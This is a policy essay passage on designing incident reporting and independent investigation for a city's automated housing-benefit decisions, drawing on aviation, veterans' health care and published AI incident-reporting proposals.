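Aviation's protection suits mistakes that do no harm. The waiver of penalties excludes accidents, and its ten-day deadline can start when a pilot should have learned of her violation. A reviewer often discovers a wrong cut only after a household has lost money, so if the city excluded harmful errors, it would lose many of the reports it needs most. The deadline could also exclude the reviewer who approved fifty wrong cuts, because her managers could say she should have noticed the word "annual" on the first payslip. The city should protect reports of harmful errors and start any deadline on the day the reviewer actually noticed the error.

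NASA can destroy its original reports because nobody has to go back and correct a past flight, but the city has to find and repay households. VA had a similar problem with its internal database, which held no names of patients or staff. The VA Office of Inspector General found that hospital safety managers had to build second systems to keep the patient details they needed. The city should therefore keep the case number and the software version, even if it deletes the reporter's name.

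The city also can't rely on reports as much as aviation does. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that the FAA's systems capture 91 per cent of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft. A bird strike is easy to recognize. Hospitals failed to capture about half of the harm in the federal study of Medicare patients, often because staff had not regarded it as harm. A wrong benefit cut can be even harder to recognize, because the file looks like any other. The city therefore needs random re-checks, since one caseworker would not notice if the software's error rate doubled.

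A public agency can gain financially from its mistakes. An airline loses heavily when an aircraft crashes, but a wrong benefit cut saves the city money until somebody challenges it. Michigan's penalty fund, for example, grew while the state's software was producing false fraud accusations. Wei and Heim point out that even regulators may avoid asking for reports that could damage their reputations. Someone outside the benefits department should therefore see the city's reports and the results of its re-checks.

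### What it could keep

VA's experience suggests that officials may report mistakes even if, unlike pilots who could die in a crash, they risk nothing themselves. VA staff filed hundreds of thousands of internal reports about dangers to patients, and the nurse who found the potassium chloride told GAO that she had reported it because she was a professional.

Staff may also be able to describe how they came to rely too heavily on software. In 2017, NASA's analysts listed overreliance on automation among aviation's ten main safety issues. Once someone had shown a reviewer that a recommendation was wrong, she could explain why she had trusted it.

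Reports need follow-up in both fields. From 2007 to 2016, NASA issued 2,100 alerts and received 887 responses, according to Connell. In a third of the responses, the recipient had acted or started to act because of the alert, and in a fifth, the recipient disputed the facts. Follow-up is easier with software because a supplier can send one correction to every customer, while a hospital that relies on training has to train each new nurse. The city's contract should set a deadline for the supplier to respond.

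### Separate channels for staff and claimants

Wei and Heim divide the design of a reporting system into seven choices. They write about general-purpose AI, such as the models behind chat tools. Companies can build these models into many products, so it may be hard to find out who uses a model or whom it has harmed. The housing-benefit software is a simpler case because the city is its known user and has a record of every household the software scored.

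The first choice is whether the reporting system is for learning or accountability. Wei and Heim find that few systems serve both purposes, because the prospect of a fine can deter people from reporting. The city could therefore have one channel for staff and another for claimants, and make the seven choices separately for each.

| Choice | Reports from staff | Complaints from claimants |
| --- | --- | --- |
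| Goal | Learning | Accountability and repayment |
| Who reports to whom | Reviewers to the safety lead | Claimants and their advisers to the benefits office |
| Type of incident | Errors and unfair treatment involving software | Any decision that seems wrong or unfair |
| Stage of the problem | Hazards, near misses and harm | Mostly harm |
| Voluntary or compulsory | Compulsory for harm, voluntary for the rest | Voluntary |
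| Reporter's identity | Confidential | Open, so the city can correct the case |
| What happens next | The safety lead looks for other affected cases and warns the supplier and other cities | An official corrects the decision and tells the safety lead if software may have caused it |

The city could let staff report anonymously, but Barach and Small warned in a 2000 paper, cited by Wei and Heim, that anonymous reports may be less reliable and can make follow-up impossible.

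The two channels have to share information about faults. If the safety lead learns from a reviewer that the software misreads bonuses, the benefits office needs to know so that it can repay people, but it does not need the reviewer's account of how she missed the error.

### When the person harmed does not know about the software

*An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), proposes three kinds of report to an independent body. Mandatory reporting would legally require organizations to report certain incidents. Voluntary reporting would let individuals and groups report other incidents. Citizen reporting would give the public, journalists and watchdogs an easy way to report what they find.

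A household can't file a citizen report about software it has never heard of. The AI Incident Database, which relies on media reports submitted by the public, contained 547 incidents by September 2023. In the example of eight reviewers who all approve wrong cuts, the city makes 400 such cuts in five months, and journalists might not hear about any of them.

The main duty to report should fall on the city, because it can tell which decisions involved software. Wei and Heim cite a study by Kesari (2023), which found that laws requiring companies to report cybersecurity incidents to state attorneys general reduced complaints of identity theft by about 10 per cent. Some states exempted encrypted data, so companies did not report breaches even when thieves had also taken the encryption key. Complaints about data breaches fell by 13 per cent in states that closed this loophole. The city's duty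 should cover every wrong decision in which software played a part, including those that an official approved, because the city could otherwise blame the official and report nothing.

The city can report only the errors it finds, and a household is often the first to know that something is wrong. The household should not have to know the cause to report the problem. A claimant could complain that the city has her income wrong, and the city's computers could attach the software's version and output to her complaint. If such complaints rose from four a month to fifteen after an update, the safety lead would have good reason to investigate, even if no claimant had mentioned software.

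The benefits office is the obvious place to receive these complaints, because people tend to complain to the organization they dealt with. In a European Commission poll that Wei and Heim cite, consumers with a faulty product told the retailer or service provider 81 per cent of the time and a government agency only 10 per cent of the time. The benefits office can pass on complaints it cannot handle. The US Coast Guard's National Response Center similarly takes reports of pollution, railway accidents and suspicious activity at sea, and sends each to the right agency.

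Advice workers could also help spot errors. A housing charity that sees five clients with misread bonuses in one week may recognize a pattern before any of the clients does. In a study of one emergency department, staff identified the most new incidents, but reports from patients, families and hospital risk managers also helped.

Some harm will still go unreported. If the software selects foreign claimants unfairly but an official finds nothing wrong with their claims, the claimants may have nothing obvious to complain about. Only a comparison of error rates between groups would show the problem, and the city should have to report the result even if nobody complains.

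### Independent investigation

After a serious failure, someone other than the city and its supplier should establish the cause, because each has a reason to blame the other. In American transport, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) does this. Wei and Heim think companies cooperate with the NTSB partly because it does not regulate them and is insulated from politics. The NTSB also lets outside parties take part in its investigations, which gives them access to information about the incident. England's Health Services Safety Investigations Body likewise investigates without attributing blame.

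Dixon and Frase propose an independent agency to find the root causes of significant AI incidents and recommend improvements. The agency could build expertise in software and might recognize when the same fault occurs in hospitals and benefits offices. But its engineers might know little about housing benefit, just as the Post Office's investigator knew little about computers, so it would need to bring in people who had worked in the service under investigation.

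Bodies with other duties have often investigated welfare systems. In Michigan, the state auditor showed that few fraud findings were upheld on appeal, and in Rotterdam, the Court of Audit warned that the city's algorithm could be biased. Both did useful work, so a government could give its auditors more engineers instead of creating a new agency. However, an auditor may choose to examine something else that year, and an ombudsman may wait for a complaint.

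A plane crash is obvious, but a software fault that wrongly cuts 400 people's benefits by £300 each may look like 400 separate disputes. The duty to call in an investigator therefore needs a numerical threshold. For example, the city might have to call one in after any software fault that led to at least 100 wrong decisions or caused one household to lose its home, even if the city had already repaid everyone.

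The evidence also has to be kept until the investigator arrives. A supplier can replace a faulty version of the system overnight, and a city may delete its logs after a few months. The city's contract should require the supplier to keep every version the city has used and let the investigator run those versions on old cases.

The investigator would also need to hear from the reviewers, who will speak more freely if nobody can use their statements to discipline them. Protecting them from prosecution too would probably require a change in Finnish law.
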